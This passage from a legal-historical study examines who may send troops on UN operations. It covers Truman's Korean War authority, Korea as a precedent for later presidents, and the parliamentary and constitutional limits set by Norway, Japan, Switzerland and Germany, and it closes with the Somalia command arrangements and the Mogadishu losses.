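Turner's constitutional defence begins with the President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. The Charter is a treaty and treaties are part of American law, so on this argument the President may use force to carry it out. Senator Warren Austin of Vermont had made the same argument in 1945. In June 1950, as American ambassador to the UN, he presented the resolution on Korea to the Council.

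Truman had no order from the Security Council to carry out. Members must obey the Council's decisions, but on 27 June the Council only recommended assistance. Turner says that a president may have authority to cooperate with the Council even where he has no duty to. That may be true, but the authority would then have to come from some power of the President's own, not from his duty to execute the law.

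State Department lawyers reached the same conclusion in a memorandum of 3 July 1950. They argued that Truman was furthering the Council's aims, but they rested his authority on the commander-in-chief power and listed 85 occasions on which earlier presidents had used troops abroad, mostly without asking Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that none came close to the scale that the Korean War reached. One was a landing in Puerto Rico in 1824 to obtain an apology for an insult to the flag. The 1916 expedition into Mexico, with 4,800 soldiers, was among the larger ones. Dudziak notes that the lawyers left out the war in the Philippines from 1899 to 1902, which was probably the nearest parallel.

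Senator Robert Taft raised the objection on 28 June, before Truman had committed any ground troops. He told the Senate that Truman had "no legal authority for what he has done", and that a president who could go to war in Korea could do the same in Malaya, Iran or South America. But he said he would vote for a resolution approving the intervention. Congress would almost certainly have authorised it that week if Truman had asked.

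Accounts differ on why Truman never asked Congress for approval. According to Turner, Truman wanted to involve Congress, but its leaders talked him out of it. Senator Connally recalled in his memoirs that Truman had telephoned to ask whether he would need a declaration of war. Connally told him that a man could shoot at a burglar without first going to the police station for permission. On 3 July Secretary of State Dean Acheson proposed that Truman address both houses and that a member of Congress then introduce a resolution of approval. Lucas, now the Senate majority leader, advised against it because the speech might sound like a request for a declaration of war. Truman dropped the idea.

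Dudziak uses many of the same papers and finds that Truman treated Congress as a political problem. She finds no sign that he or his advisers seriously discussed congressional authorisation between 25 and 30 June. George Elsey, an aide who kept a close record of events, thought 27 June had been the right moment for a resolution, "but apparently nobody thought of it at that time". He believed that by early July it was too late to get a nearly unanimous vote. At the 3 July meeting, only Secretary Snyder remarked that they were "going along a new road".

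If Connally's story is accurate, somebody did think of it, but he published the story four years later and it flatters him. The documents from the time fit Dudziak's account better. On 25 June Truman did ask for a message to Congress, but to report the steps he had taken. Senator Alexander Smith, who attended the meeting on 27 June, said the next day that he supported the decision wholeheartedly but that nobody had asked for the senators' advice.

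Whoever is right about this, Connally and Lucas could advise Truman to avoid a debate, but they had no legal power to consent on behalf of both houses.

Turner's more practical argument is that seeking approval from Congress could have taken too long. A few critics could have held up a resolution in the Senate for days, and the American ambassador in Seoul reported that Truman's announcement of air and naval support had been crucial in keeping South Korean resistance from collapsing. The Council on Foreign Relations replies that Congress was in session and had declared war on Japan within hours of being asked in 1941. Even if Turner is right about the first week, Truman could have acted first and asked for approval afterwards. Turner recommends this when there is no time for a vote beforehand, and credits Fisher with handling the option well.

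The emergency seems a reasonable justification for Truman ordering the first air strikes without a vote in Congress, but not for three years of war without one.

Some scholars think Congress consented in other ways. House members cheered when Truman's announcement reached them on 27 June, then voted 315 to 4 to extend the draft. Congress later funded the war. Dudziak answers that legislators usually rally to a president once troops are in danger, so their support is weak evidence of whether they thought he could start the war alone. Their support also gave them little influence over the war's scope. On 28 June Senator Ralph Flanders said that crossing the 38th parallel would need authorisation from Congress, and Lucas wholeheartedly agreed. Both men retracted this after Truman committed ground troops. American forces invaded the North that autumn, and China entered the war.

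No court ever ruled on whether Truman had the power to fight in Korea. The Supreme Court came closest in 1952, when it struck down his seizure of private steel mills, which he had justified as necessary for the war. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that no doctrine seemed to him "more sinister and alarming" than one that let a president enlarge his power at home by sending troops into a foreign venture.

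### Korea as a precedent

The absence of a ruling has been very useful to executive-branch lawyers, who often work out the President's powers from what past presidents have done, a method known as the gloss of history. In 1970 William Rehnquist, who then headed the Office of Legal Counsel, described Korea as the "high water mark" of executive action without express approval from Congress. He treated Congress's acquiescence as strong evidence that Truman had acted lawfully.

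Dudziak traces two arguments from Korea through the later opinions. The first is that Truman's refusal to call the fighting a war helped narrow what counts as a war under the Constitution, and that almost any later operation looks small beside Korea. The second is the State Department's 1950 claim that the survival of an effective UN was a "paramount United States interest", which became a reason for presidents to use force on their own authority. The Office of Legal Counsel quoted that claim in its 2004 opinion on Haiti and cited the Korean example again in its 2011 opinion on Libya. Fisher (2011), in *Obama's Military Commitment in Libya*, criticized the President for seeking legal support from the Security Council and NATO instead of Congress.

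Her most damaging discovery is that the State Department Bulletin's version of the 3 July memorandum, which lawyers and scholars usually cite, lacks five paragraphs that appear in a House report. Those paragraphs set out the order of events and show that Truman ordered force before the Council authorised it. Readers of the shorter text could easily assume that he was responding to the Council's request.

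Dudziak's broader complaint is that the lawyers still rely on the history as it was understood in 1950. Truman thought that Stalin was behind the invasion and that more attacks might follow elsewhere. Soviet and Chinese records opened decades later show that North Korea's leaders took the initiative and that Stalin was at first reluctant. These records are a good reason to distrust the sense of urgency in the old opinions, but they are less helpful in judging whether Truman acted lawfully, because a president has to decide on the information available at the time.

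Korea is also a weak precedent under the method that Justice Felix Frankfurter used in the steel case. He was describing a practice that was "systematic, unbroken", long known to Congress and never questioned. Korea was the first war of its size since the Second World War that a president had entered without Congress, and Taft questioned it within two days of the order. Some government lawyers seem to have noticed this weakness. In a 2014 opinion on air strikes in Iraq, the Office of Legal Counsel took no position on whether the Korean deployment had been small enough for a president to order alone. In 2018, however, it cited Korea four times in support of strikes on Syria.

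### Lending troops and using them

In 1949, Gross testified for the State Department that the President needed legislation to lend a few hundred technicians. About a year later, in 1950, the department told Congress that Truman needed no legislation to fight in Korea. Turner reconciles the two positions in a footnote, arguing that a president may need legislation to assign troops to the Security Council's control, but not to deploy them under his own command in support of a Council resolution.

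This distinction has some logic, because a state that lends soldiers gives an outside body a say in what they do, and the legislature may want to approve the terms first. When the President keeps command, nobody outside the government gains authority over the troops. But the distinction does not depend on how dangerous the operation is. Under the Act as amended in 1949, a president who wanted to lend the UN 1,200 truce observers would exceed the limit in section 7. Neither section 6 nor section 7 would restrict him if he sent 200,000 soldiers to fight under an American general at the Council's recommendation. Any restriction would have to come from the Constitution or another statute.

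A legislature that mainly wants to keep its soldiers out of wars therefore needs a rule about sending them, whoever commands them. The Senate tried to set a similar rule in 1951, during the Korean War, when Truman planned to send 100,000 troops to Western Europe to strengthen NATO. He claimed that as commander-in-chief he could send troops anywhere in the world. According to the Congressional Research Service, the dispute ended in a compromise resolution that approved the transfer but called for Congress to authorise any troops beyond four divisions.

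## 1949–1994: Norway, Japan, Switzerland and Germany set their own conditions

The American law of 1945, as amended in 1949, covers lending soldiers to the UN but contains very little about sending them to fight. Other states set different limits. Norway's constitution restricts the transfer of troops into foreign service, while Japan's restricts the use of force. Swiss voters decided in a referendum whether to have a UN battalion. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament must vote on every armed deployment abroad, whoever commands it.

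### Norway: troops in foreign service

Article 25 of the Norwegian Constitution of 1814 makes the King commander-in-chief, a power the government exercises today. It also forbids transferring Norwegian forces to the service of foreign powers without the consent of the Storting, the parliament. The clause fits the eighteenth-century practice of rulers hiring out whole regiments to one another much better than it fits a UN mission.

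It is unclear whether Norway's clause on transferring soldiers to the service of a "foreign power" covers a battalion that joins a UN force. The UN is an organisation of states and not obviously a foreign power, and a government that hands over only operational control may not have transferred its soldiers to anyone's service. The wording could mean that the clause applies only when Norway gives up full command, which modern states hardly ever do, or whenever a foreign general can give the orders, which would cover nearly every UN and NATO mission. In practice, Norwegian governments consult an enlarged foreign affairs and defence committee of the Storting in private before they send troops. This gives party leaders a say but produces no public vote.

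Norway added Article 115 to its constitution in 1962 as Article 93 and renumbered it in 2014. It lets the Storting allow an international organisation that Norway belongs to, or is joining, to exercise powers that normally belong to the Norwegian authorities. These powers must be within a defined field and cannot include the power to change the constitution. Consent requires three-quarters of the votes, with at least two-thirds of the members present, so 43 members can block it when all 169 vote. The Storting used this procedure in 1992 to approve the agreement that ties Norway to the European Union's single market.

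The article does not apply to an organisation whose decisions bind Norway only under international law. A Security Council embargo, for example, binds the Norwegian state, which then has to make its own rules for Norwegian companies, so UN membership does not require a three-quarters vote. The article would apply to a body that could give binding orders to people in Norway without going through the government.

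### Japan: a limit on fighting

Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war and the threat or use of force as a means of settling international disputes, and declares that Japan will not maintain armed forces. Governments have read it as allowing self-defence, and Japan set up its Self-Defense Forces in 1954. The Supreme Court has mostly avoided ruling on the issue. In 1959 it declined to review Japan's defence treaty with the United States because it considered this a political question. It remarked in passing that Article 9 had not taken away the country's right to defend itself, according to a commentary by the German international lawyer Nolte, *Bundeswehreinsätze in kollektiven Sicherheitssystemen* (1994).

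On 2 June 1954, the upper house of Japan's parliament, the Diet, resolved that the new forces should not go overseas. The resolution carried great political weight for more than thirty years, although it was not a statute and any later Diet could pass a law that contradicted it.

Japanese officials had long wanted the country to take part in UN peacekeeping. Sado (2015), in *冷戦終結とPKOへの参加*, traces Japan's dealings with peacekeeping to the 1950s, when Japan joined the UN and made "UN-centrism" one of the three principles of its diplomacy. In February 1966 the Foreign Ministry drafted a bill on cooperation with UN resolutions that mentioned military personnel (Ishizuka, 2023). In the 1980s an advisory panel under a former ambassador to the UN encouraged Japan to take part in peacekeeping. Japan sent minesweepers to the Persian Gulf in 1991, but the Diet did not provide a legal basis for peacekeeping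 until 1992.

The Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Cooperation with United Nations Peacekeeping Operations and Other Operations* (1992) gave the forces that basis. The government attached five conditions to it:

1. The parties to the conflict have agreed to a ceasefire.
2. The parties, and the country where the mission operates, consent to the mission and to Japan's part in it.
3. The mission stays impartial.
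4. Japan may withdraw if any of these conditions ceases to hold.
5. Japanese personnel use weapons only to the minimum extent needed to protect life.

Under these conditions, Japan can join a peacekeeping mission if the people being policed consent, but it cannot join enforcement action against a state that resists. The Diet must also approve before units take on the tasks closest to soldiering, such as patrolling a buffer zone or monitoring disarmament, though the government may seek approval afterwards if the Diet is not sitting. The Diet suspended these tasks when it passed the Act and did not lift the suspension until 2001.

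Japan had promised in Article 9 not to use force, and it would break that promise if a foreign UN commander ordered its soldiers into a fight. In the Diet debates, the government therefore distinguished between "command" and "instructions". It said that Japanese units would follow the UN commander's instructions (*sashizu*), but Japan would keep the power to command them and to enforce its orders through discipline.

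The responsible minister in Tokyo issues written procedures for the contingent, which the soldiers must obey. The Act requires these procedures to conform to the UN's instructions. If the force commander wants a road repaired, the engineers receive a Japanese order that matches the UN's. The duty to conform does not cover suspending work or withdrawing, so Tokyo can stop its troops if the ceasefire collapses, even if the UN wants them to continue.

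In routine operations, Japan's arrangement differs little from operational control. But it is hard to reconcile with the UN's ban on acting on national instructions, since Japanese soldiers act only on such instructions. The conflict would show only in a crisis, if the UN and the Japanese government gave opposing orders, one to stay and the other to stop. The government said openly that it expected its own order to prevail in such a case.

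Later amendments have loosened the limits on weapons more than the limits on missions. In 2001 the Diet allowed personnel to use weapons to protect others as well as themselves and their colleagues. *Japan NATO Security Cooperation* (Japan Institute of International Affairs, 2019) describes this change as part of a gradual relaxation that began with the 1992 Act. Peacekeeping was again one of the main points of contention in the 2015 security laws, according to *Passage of Peace and Security Legislation* (Canon Institute for Global Studies, 2015).

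According to Komeito (2015), the junior party in the governing coalition, Japanese peacekeepers may now protect other countries' troops and local residents, and Japan may join missions outside the UN under conditions similar to the original five. The government relaxed the fifth condition so that, where the host's consent is stable, personnel may use weapons for these protective tasks as well as for their own safety.

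The same laws codified a limited right to use force when an attack on another country threatens Japan's survival. Earlier governments had held that Article 9 forbade any defence of other countries. This change concerns Japan's alliances and has little effect on peacekeeping, where the ceasefire and consent conditions still apply. Japanese engineers in South Sudan received the new rescue task in November 2016 and had left by the end of May 2017.

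### Switzerland: the voters refuse, then agree

The Swiss government proposed a law on troops for peacekeeping operations in August 1992. According to the Schweizer Parlament's *Schweizerische Blauhelmtruppen* (1993), the upper chamber amended the draft in March 1993, the lower chamber agreed to it in June, and the law was ready on 18 June. In Switzerland, 50,000 voters can demand a referendum on a new statute. Opponents of the law secured one, which was held on 12 June 1994.

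Swiss voters rejected the peacekeeping law by 1,203,736 votes to 899,626, according to the official result (Schweizerischer Bundesrat, 1994). The UN would therefore get no Swiss battalion. The other two federal proposals on the ballot that day also failed. A majority of voters supported one of them, easier naturalisation for young foreigners, but it changed the constitution and so also needed a majority of the cantons. The peacekeeping law needed only a majority of voters, and the Nationalmuseum (2025), Switzerland's national museum, describes its rejection as the clearest defeat of the day.

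*Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 12. Juni 1994*, the survey report by Wernli, Sciarini and Barranco, gives the turnout as 45.8%, so the 57.2% who voted no were about a quarter of the electorate. Switzerland was also not yet a member of the UN, and voters were being asked to lend a battalion to an organisation the country had declined to join. Both facts limit what can be concluded from the size of the defeat. Even so, the voters blocked a supply of troops that government and parliament had both agreed to, a risk that does not arise when the deciding vote is held in Congress or the Bundestag.

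In June 2001 the government asked voters a narrower question, whether to let Swiss soldiers on peace missions carry weapons to protect themselves and carry out their task. Most of the large parties supported the change, although seven cantonal branches of the Social Democrats did not follow the national party. The business federation Economiesuisse helped to pay for the campaign. Opponents appealed to Swiss neutrality. The government answered that armed troops were compatible with neutrality and accused the campaign group AUNS of knowingly spreading lies. The defence minister, Samuel Schmid, received death threats. This account of the campaign comes from Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums. The amendment passed with 51% of the vote.

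Swiss law still requires a peace mission to have a mandate from the UN or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The soldiers must be volunteers, and they may not take part in combat to enforce peace. The government can order a mission itself, but parliament must approve an armed one that involves more than 100 soldiers or lasts longer than three weeks. In urgent cases, parliament can give its approval afterwards. Removing the ban on peace enforcement would require a change to the statute, which could face another referendum.

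### Germany: may the army take part at all?

On 12 July 1994, a month after the Swiss vote, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court issued the most thorough judgment of any court on these questions (BVerfGE 90, 286). The Social Democrats, who were in opposition, and the Free Democrats, who were part of the government, had both challenged the government over the use of troops abroad.

The case concerned three operations. From the Adriatic, German ships and aircraft were helping NATO and the Western European Union, a smaller defence alliance, monitor an embargo on what was left of Yugoslavia. German airmen were flying in NATO's AWACS radar aircraft, which helped enforce a no-fly zone over Bosnia. A German contingent had gone to Somalia with the UN force there, UNOSOM II, whose Turkish commander had operational control over the contingent.

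Article 87a of the Basic Law, the German constitution, allows the armed forces to be used for purposes other than defence only where the Basic Law expressly permits it. Article 24(2), which does not mention soldiers, lets the federation join "a system of mutual collective security" and accept limits on its sovereignty in doing so. Together, the two articles seem to forbid what the government had done, and for years many German politicians believed they did.

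The court disagreed unanimously. It held that permission to join a collective security system includes permission to take on the typical duties of membership, including supplying troops. Article 24(2) had been in the Basic Law since 1949. Parliament added the restriction in Article 87a in 1968, while debating the army's use inside Germany during an emergency. The Federal Republic was not then in the UN and did not expect to join soon, so the court saw no sign that anyone had meant to narrow the older article.

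This is persuasive on the history of 1968 but less so on 1949. The court cited the drafters' rejection of a motion by a Communist delegate, Renner, which would have barred any collective security system from demanding military help. Nolte points out that the motion contained several other demands, so nobody can tell which of them the drafters were rejecting. He suspects that they agreed on the principle of joining such a system and avoided the details because they knew they would disagree about them. He thinks this left the court free to fill in the details.

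Peacekeeping raised a further difficulty because the UN Charter has no article on it. The judges treated peacekeeping forces as part of the UN system "as it has developed through the practical application of the UN charter", in the translation printed in The Moscow Times' *Germany Allows Its Troops to Join UN Missions*. Germany had joined the UN in 1973 with its legislature's approval, which covered the Charter's practical application as well as its text.

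The court also ruled that defensive alliances such as NATO can be systems of collective security, as long as they are strictly committed to keeping the peace. Nolte thinks the court could have avoided deciding this, because all three operations were carrying out Security Council resolutions. But the ruling greatly widened what Germany could do. An operation that needs no Security Council mandate, such as a peacekeeping force that every party has invited, can now proceed through NATO alone.

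### Germany: was UN command a transfer of sovereignty?

The opponents also argued from Article 24(1) of the Basic Law, which requires a statute before Germany transfers sovereign powers to an international body. If giving a UN general operational control was such a transfer, the government needed a specific law for it and did not have one.

The court held that UN command over the contingent only restricted German sovereignty, which Article 24(2) permits. The UN could direct the contingent but could not issue orders with direct effect inside Germany. The German History in Documents and Images' *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr (July 12, 1994)*, a translation of the court's own summary, states the general rule that once the legislature has approved entry into a system, its approval also covers service under that system's military command, to the extent that the founding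 treaty already envisaged it.

For the Somalia deployment, the relevant founding treaty was the UN Charter. The court read Article 42 as allowing states to volunteer troops and place them under UN command, as they had done since 1956. The letters in which Germany handed over operational control therefore needed no separate approval as a treaty.

The judges voted 5 to 3 that the law of 1973 covered operational control by the UN commander, one of the closest votes in the case. On the equivalent point about NATO, they voted 7 to 1. The judgment gives no reasons for the three dissenting votes. A judge could reasonably have thought that the legislature of 1973 had agreed to less in the UN's case, because NATO has had integrated headquarters for decades, while the UN Charter left command to be worked out later.

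Nolte has a different doubt, based on the same court's 1984 decision that Germany had transferred sovereign powers when it let the American president decide on the firing of missiles based in Germany. Germany could withdraw that permission at any time, but in a crisis it probably could not have done so in practice. Nolte argues that operational control over soldiers in the field is much the same, because a government can take it back in theory but often cannot in the middle of an operation. He thinks the court should have explained why the cases differed, and he found its attempt unconvincing. He also doubts that the court's clear distinction will last if states one day agree to binding limits on their right to recall troops.

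The judges split four to four on whether the government had changed the NATO treaty without asking parliament, and a tie meant that the court could not find a breach. After the Cold War, NATO's members had issued declarations that gave the alliance new tasks, including support for UN missions. Four judges considered these declarations non-binding political statements, and the other four disagreed. Nolte does not fully agree with either group, but he gives a good example against the first. The members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization could not decide to have its staff monitor air traffic, he says, because an international organisation can act only within the tasks its treaty gives it. Requiring a legislature to approve a treaty gives it little protection if governments can later expand those tasks by declaration.

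### Germany: why parliament still had to vote

The government had won on nearly everything up to this point, but it lost on the issue that came to matter most, parliamentary consent. The court held that every deployment of armed forces requires the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, in principle beforehand. The government had therefore broken the constitution by sending troops to the Adriatic, Bosnia and Somalia on its own decisions of 1992 and 1993.

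No article of the Basic Law says this in so many words. The court inferred it from a tradition and from a pattern.

Germany first required the consent of the elected Reichstag for a declaration of war in October 1918, through a constitutional amendment passed in the last days of the Empire. The Weimar constitution of 1919 required a law to declare war. When West Germany rearmed in 1956, a new Article 59a gave the Bundestag the power to determine whether the country had to defend itself. Other constitutional provisions also give parliament oversight of the armed forces. The Bundestag's defence committee has the powers of a committee of inquiry, a parliamentary commissioner protects soldiers' rights, and the budget must show the size and basic organisation of the forces. The Federal Constitutional Court concluded from this history and these provisions that Germany has a "parliamentary army",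 which the constitution does not leave to the executive alone.

Parliament repealed Article 59a in 1968, but the court said nobody had meant to take the decision away from the Bundestag. The reform kept a parliamentary vote for an attack on German territory, and other uses of the army looked purely theoretical at the time. A government note reproduced in the judgment gives some support to this. During the drafting, ministers discussed a clause on fighting that might not involve an attack on Germany. One called it superfluous because he could not imagine such a case. Another thought such cases could arise, but that the distinction would be hard to explain to the public, especially as it would mean bringing up Vietnam. The cabinet removed the clause.

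That shows an oversight or political caution, not quite a constitutional rule. Nolte calls parts of the judgment doctrinally daring but defends it on practical grounds. If the court had left deployments wholly to the government, the Basic Law would have closely controlled a defensive war but placed no control on a UN operation that might be equally fateful. If it had barred deployments abroad until parliament amended the constitution, it would have defeated the purpose of Article 24(2). He thinks requiring a parliamentary vote was the least bad option. That seems right, although his argument is more about consequences than about the text.

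### What the German rule covers

The rule applies to armed forces sent under Security Council resolutions, whether or not they have enforcement powers and however their command is organised. A German company under a German colonel therefore needs the same parliamentary consent as one under a UN general, even though much of the argument had been about the transfer of operational control.

The court refused to exempt traditional peacekeeping because the boundary between peacekeeping and enforcement had become too blurred. Peacekeepers may use force in self-defence, which the UN had come to define as including resistance to people who forcibly stop them from doing their job. The court exempted only relief work in which soldiers are not drawn into armed operations.

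Germany's Somalia contingent shows how widely the requirement for Bundestag approval applies. It went to an area that the UN had described as pacified, to supply other troops and help the population, and it had no mandate to coerce anyone. Nolte compares the American War Powers Resolution of 1973, which concerns troops in hostilities or in situations where hostilities are clearly imminent. He thinks the German mission would not have reached that threshold, yet it clearly needed a Bundestag vote. He finds the German rule too broad at the edges. He cannot see what warships that do little more than watch merchant traffic on the high seas have to do with a decision on war and peace, and he thinks a public debate might inflame the conflict.

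The Bundestag decides on deployments by simple majority, as Zimmermann notes in *25 Jahre Rechtsprechung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu „Out of area“-Einsätzen der Bundeswehr*, a briefing for its members. Parliament can refuse a deployment but cannot order one. The government decides how the operation runs, how large it is and how long it lasts, and handles coordination with international organisations.

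In urgent danger, the German government may vote for an operation in NATO or the UN and start carrying it out before the Bundestag approves, but it must bring the matter to the Bundestag without delay and recall the troops if the Bundestag demands it. Robert Turner, who defended Truman's power to fight in Korea, recommended a similar procedure for presidents who have no time for a vote, but in Germany it is mandatory.

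### The conflict with Article 43

If the Bundestag must approve every deployment, Germany cannot promise the Security Council troops on call under Article 43. The court did not discuss this consequence in its judgment. Senator Wheeler's amendment posed the same problem in 1945.

Nolte sees a serious conflict between parliamentary control of deployments and Article 43 of the Charter. In 1947 the permanent members of the Security Council agreed that states could recall forces promised under Article 43 only for their own self-defence or, at most, in a narrowly defined national emergency. A parliamentary right of recall would not have met these conditions. He argues that if a few other important states also insisted on a parliamentary vote each time, the central part of the Charter's system could never come into being. The exception for urgent danger does not solve this, because the Council still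 could not know whether the Bundestag would end the operation.

Nolte accepts that Germany breaks no legal duty by insisting on a parliamentary vote, since Article 43 obliges states only to negotiate. But he thinks this argument misses the point, because the system presupposes that members are willing to take part on its terms. He proposes that the legislature use Article 24(1) of the Basic Law to transfer to the UN, by ordinary statute, the power to call on specified German units. This would waive the later vote without amending the constitution. The result would closely resemble section 6 of the American Act, under which the legislature votes on the agreement but not each time the UN calls on the troops.

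Nobody has needed to try this. As long as the Security Council only authorises states to act, their participation is voluntary, and international law allows them to decide on it by any domestic procedure they choose.

### The Act of 2005

The court had invited parliament to work out the details, and the Bundestag did so in the *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (Parliamentary Participation Act), which came into force on 24 March 2005. In its request for approval, the government sets out the mission's task, area, legal basis, maximum number of troops, duration and cost. The Bundestag may accept or reject the request but cannot amend it.

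Minor missions go through a simplified procedure. The government circulates its request to members of the Bundestag, which counts as having consented unless a parliamentary group or 5% of the members ask for a full debate within seven days. Nolte had suggested leaving such cases to a committee instead. The *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2005), as officially published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, lists the typical cases: a reconnaissance party armed only for self-defence, and individual soldiers on exchange with allied forces or serving in UN, NATO or EU missions. The procedure also covers extensions of a mission on unchanged terms, according to the Universität Göttingen's *Das neue Gesetz über die parlamentarische Beteiligung*.

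A German officer on a UN mission's staff therefore seldom causes a debate, and a German battalion always requires a vote.

The Act follows the court's rule for urgent cases and also lets the government act without prior consent to rescue people from special danger when a public debate would put their lives at risk. The government must still inform the Bundestag before and during the mission and request consent as soon as it can. It must end the mission if the Bundestag refuses.

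The judgment had left it unclear whether the Bundestag could withdraw its consent once given. Nolte argued that it should be able to, because missions change: the Somalia contingent was sent to supply troops who never arrived, and then did other work. He also thought that members who were sure they could withdraw consent would be willing to give it in broader terms, which would leave fewer disputes for the court. The 2005 Act confirmed the right of recall, and the *Begründung Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2012), the explanatory memorandum to the bill, presents this as a clarification of existing law.

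In early 2003, shortly before and during the invasion of Iraq, NATO sent AWACS surveillance aircraft to monitor Turkish airspace, and the German government decided that the Bundestag did not need to vote on German participation. The aircraft carry no weapons, but they can direct fighters. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2008), Germans made up about a third of the crews and took part in all 105 flights. The court held that the Bundestag should have voted because there was a concrete prospect that the crews would be drawn into fighting.

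The other ruling arose from the 2011 evacuation of civilians from Libya. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Zur Reichweite des wehrverfassungsrechtlichen Parlamentsvorbehalts für den Einsatz bewaffneter Streitkräfte in Eilfällen* (2015) confirmed that the rule covers all armed deployments abroad, including those outside any collective security system. But if an urgent mission ends before the Bundestag could have considered it, the government does not have to seek approval afterwards, because a vote could no longer stop the mission.

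### Can allies rely on shared units?

The AWACS crews are the hardest case for the German rule. When one country supplies a third of an aircraft's crew, its parliament can come close to grounding an aircraft that several other countries have paid for. As European armies merged more of their units to save money, allies began to ask whether the German troops in those units would deploy.

In 2014 the Bundestag set up a commission under Volker Rühe, a former defence minister, to look into this. Its report of June 2015 recommended keeping the Bundestag's vote on deployments. The Bundestag had never turned down a government request, so the commission had no example of a refusal that had let an ally down. It proposed that the government report every year on the shared capabilities that depended on German troops, and that the Bundestag debate the report, so that members would know before any crisis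 how a refusal would affect the allies. It also wanted the law to state that service in permanent multinational headquarters does not normally need consent.

The annual debate would have been only a political commitment. It would not have given allies certainty, since the Bundestag could praise a joint unit and still vote against using it months later. A bill based on the report reached parliament in 2016, but the Bundestag never passed it.

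One reason the Bundestag has approved every request to deploy troops is that in a parliamentary system the government normally has a majority. Nolte predicted in 1994 that Germany would therefore be no less able to act than other states. He added that members who want to defy the government over troops must be ready to face a vote of confidence. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied the deployment of troops after the September 11 attacks to such a vote, which he won by 336 to 326. Some potential requests also never reach the Bundestag, because a government that expects opposition can decide not to make them.

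Allies had more reason to worry about the German government than about parliament. In March 2011, after abstaining in the Security Council vote on the use of force in Libya, Germany withdrew its crews from NATO's AWACS flights over the Mediterranean. The government had never asked the Bundestag to approve German participation, so parliament had not refused it.

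## 1992–1994: Somalia and Presidential Decision Directive 25

In Somalia, a Turkish general had operational control of both Germany's soldiers and about 3,000 Americans. The German deployment went before the country's Constitutional Court. In the United States, the political dispute led to a law in November 1993 that cut off money for the operation, and to Presidential Decision Directive 25, on peacekeeping, in May 1994.

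American service in UN missions was already growing. President George H. W. Bush sent a field hospital to Croatia and observers to Cambodia, Kuwait and Western Sahara. President Clinton, who took office in January 1993, added infantry. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 600 American soldiers went to patrol Macedonia's border under a Swedish commander.

Clinton's officials began a review of peacekeeping policy that lasted about a year. They had to decide which missions the United States should vote for in the Security Council, which it should join, who would command its troops and how much it would pay. Records at the Clinton Presidential Library include Defense Department memos from 1993 recommending changes to the draft directive. The officials had not finished the review when American soldiers died in Mogadishu in October 1993.

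### Who commanded which Americans

The UN set up a mission in April 1992 to protect famine relief in Somalia. Conditions got worse, and in December the Security Council authorised a coalition under an American general, which secured the relief routes in the south. On 4 May 1993 the coalition handed over to a second UN operation, UNOSOM II, under Lieutenant General Çevik Bir of Turkey. The Council gave the new force enforcement powers under Chapter VII and emphasised disarming Somalia's factions. The force was badly unprepared for this. Its headquarters had 22% of its authorised staff in May, according to *The Effort to Save Somalia*, an official history from the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

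Clinton issued a directive on 19 May 1993 that set the American chain of command and divided the troops by job. Three months later, he sent Task Force Ranger, a special operations unit, to Somalia.

| American force | Strength | Operational control | Direction in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics and support troops | About 2,900 in May 1993 | Bir, for the UN | Bir |
| Quick Reaction Force | About 1,100 in May 1993 | US Central Command | Major General Thomas Montgomery, an American; in some circumstances a UN sector commander |
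| Task Force Ranger | 440 from late August 1993 | American chain of command | Major General William Garrison, an American |

The May figures come from *Peace Operations* (1994), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Montgomery was both Bir's deputy and the commander of US forces in Somalia, so he was part of both the UN and US chains of command.

The Congressional Research Service describes the combat troops as "solely under a U.S. chain of command", which slightly oversimplifies the Quick Reaction Force's position. Under Clinton's directive, the force would work for Bir once it deployed, and a UN sector commander could sometimes give it tactical direction. But Washington and the UN had to specify in advance the emergencies that would justify using it, and the United States kept the power to decide whether to commit American combat troops.

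Task Force Ranger was further removed from UN command. U.S. Special Operations Command's *Task Force Ranger Operations in Somalia 3-4 October 1993* (1994) states that its mission was to capture the faction leader Mohammed Farah Aideed and others and turn them over to UNOSOM II. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the Rangers operated "well outside the U.N. command structure", although they consulted UN commanders shortly before a raid on a house on 14 September. Those commanders approved the raid without checking with UN officers who knew that the house belonged to an ally, the chief of the new Somali police.

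The logistics troops raise a harder legal question than the Rangers do. Section 7 of the UN Participation Act could not cover them, because there were far more than 1,000 and because UNOSOM II had enforcement powers under Chapter VII. There was also no Article 43 agreement for Congress to approve under section 6. A 1961 foreign aid law offered another possible basis. It lets the President make any officer or employee of a US agency available to an international organisation, either to join its staff or to provide technical and professional services. The Congressional Research Service notes that administrations have used this law to send specialised military personnel to international units. Truck drivers and supply clerks fit its wording fairly well, but an infantry brigade would not, so a president who wanted to lend one would have had to rely on the commander-in-chief power.

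### Did UN command cause the losses in Mogadishu?

On 5 June 1993 Aideed's militia ambushed a Pakistani convoy in Mogadishu and killed 24 soldiers. The next day the Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" against those responsible, including their arrest. Jonathan Howe, the American admiral who headed the UN mission, then telephoned Washington almost daily to ask for special operations troops. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, opposed sending them, as did General Joseph Hoar, the head of Central Command, who put the chance of catching Aideed at one in four.

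They changed their minds in August, after a mine killed four Americans and another wounded four more. Powell recommended the deployment to Les Aspin, the Secretary of Defense, who approved it and told Clinton afterwards.

On the afternoon of 3 October the task force stormed a building near the Olympic Hotel and seized 24 of Aideed's men. As the troops prepared to leave, militiamen shot down a helicopter with rocket-propelled grenades, and then a second two miles away. About ninety men formed a perimeter around the first wreck and could not get out. Two American relief columns had to turn back. Montgomery then assembled a larger column, with four working Pakistani tanks and 28 Malaysian armoured carriers, which set off at 11.15 pm and reached the crash sites at about 2.30 am. Eighteen Americans and two Malaysians died, and 84 Americans were wounded. The Somalis put their own dead at 312.

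These Americans died under US command, though it is commonly claimed that they died because they were under UN command. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Garrison's Senate testimony in May 1994 that he had ordered the Rangers into action himself, and every superior who had authorised their mission was American.

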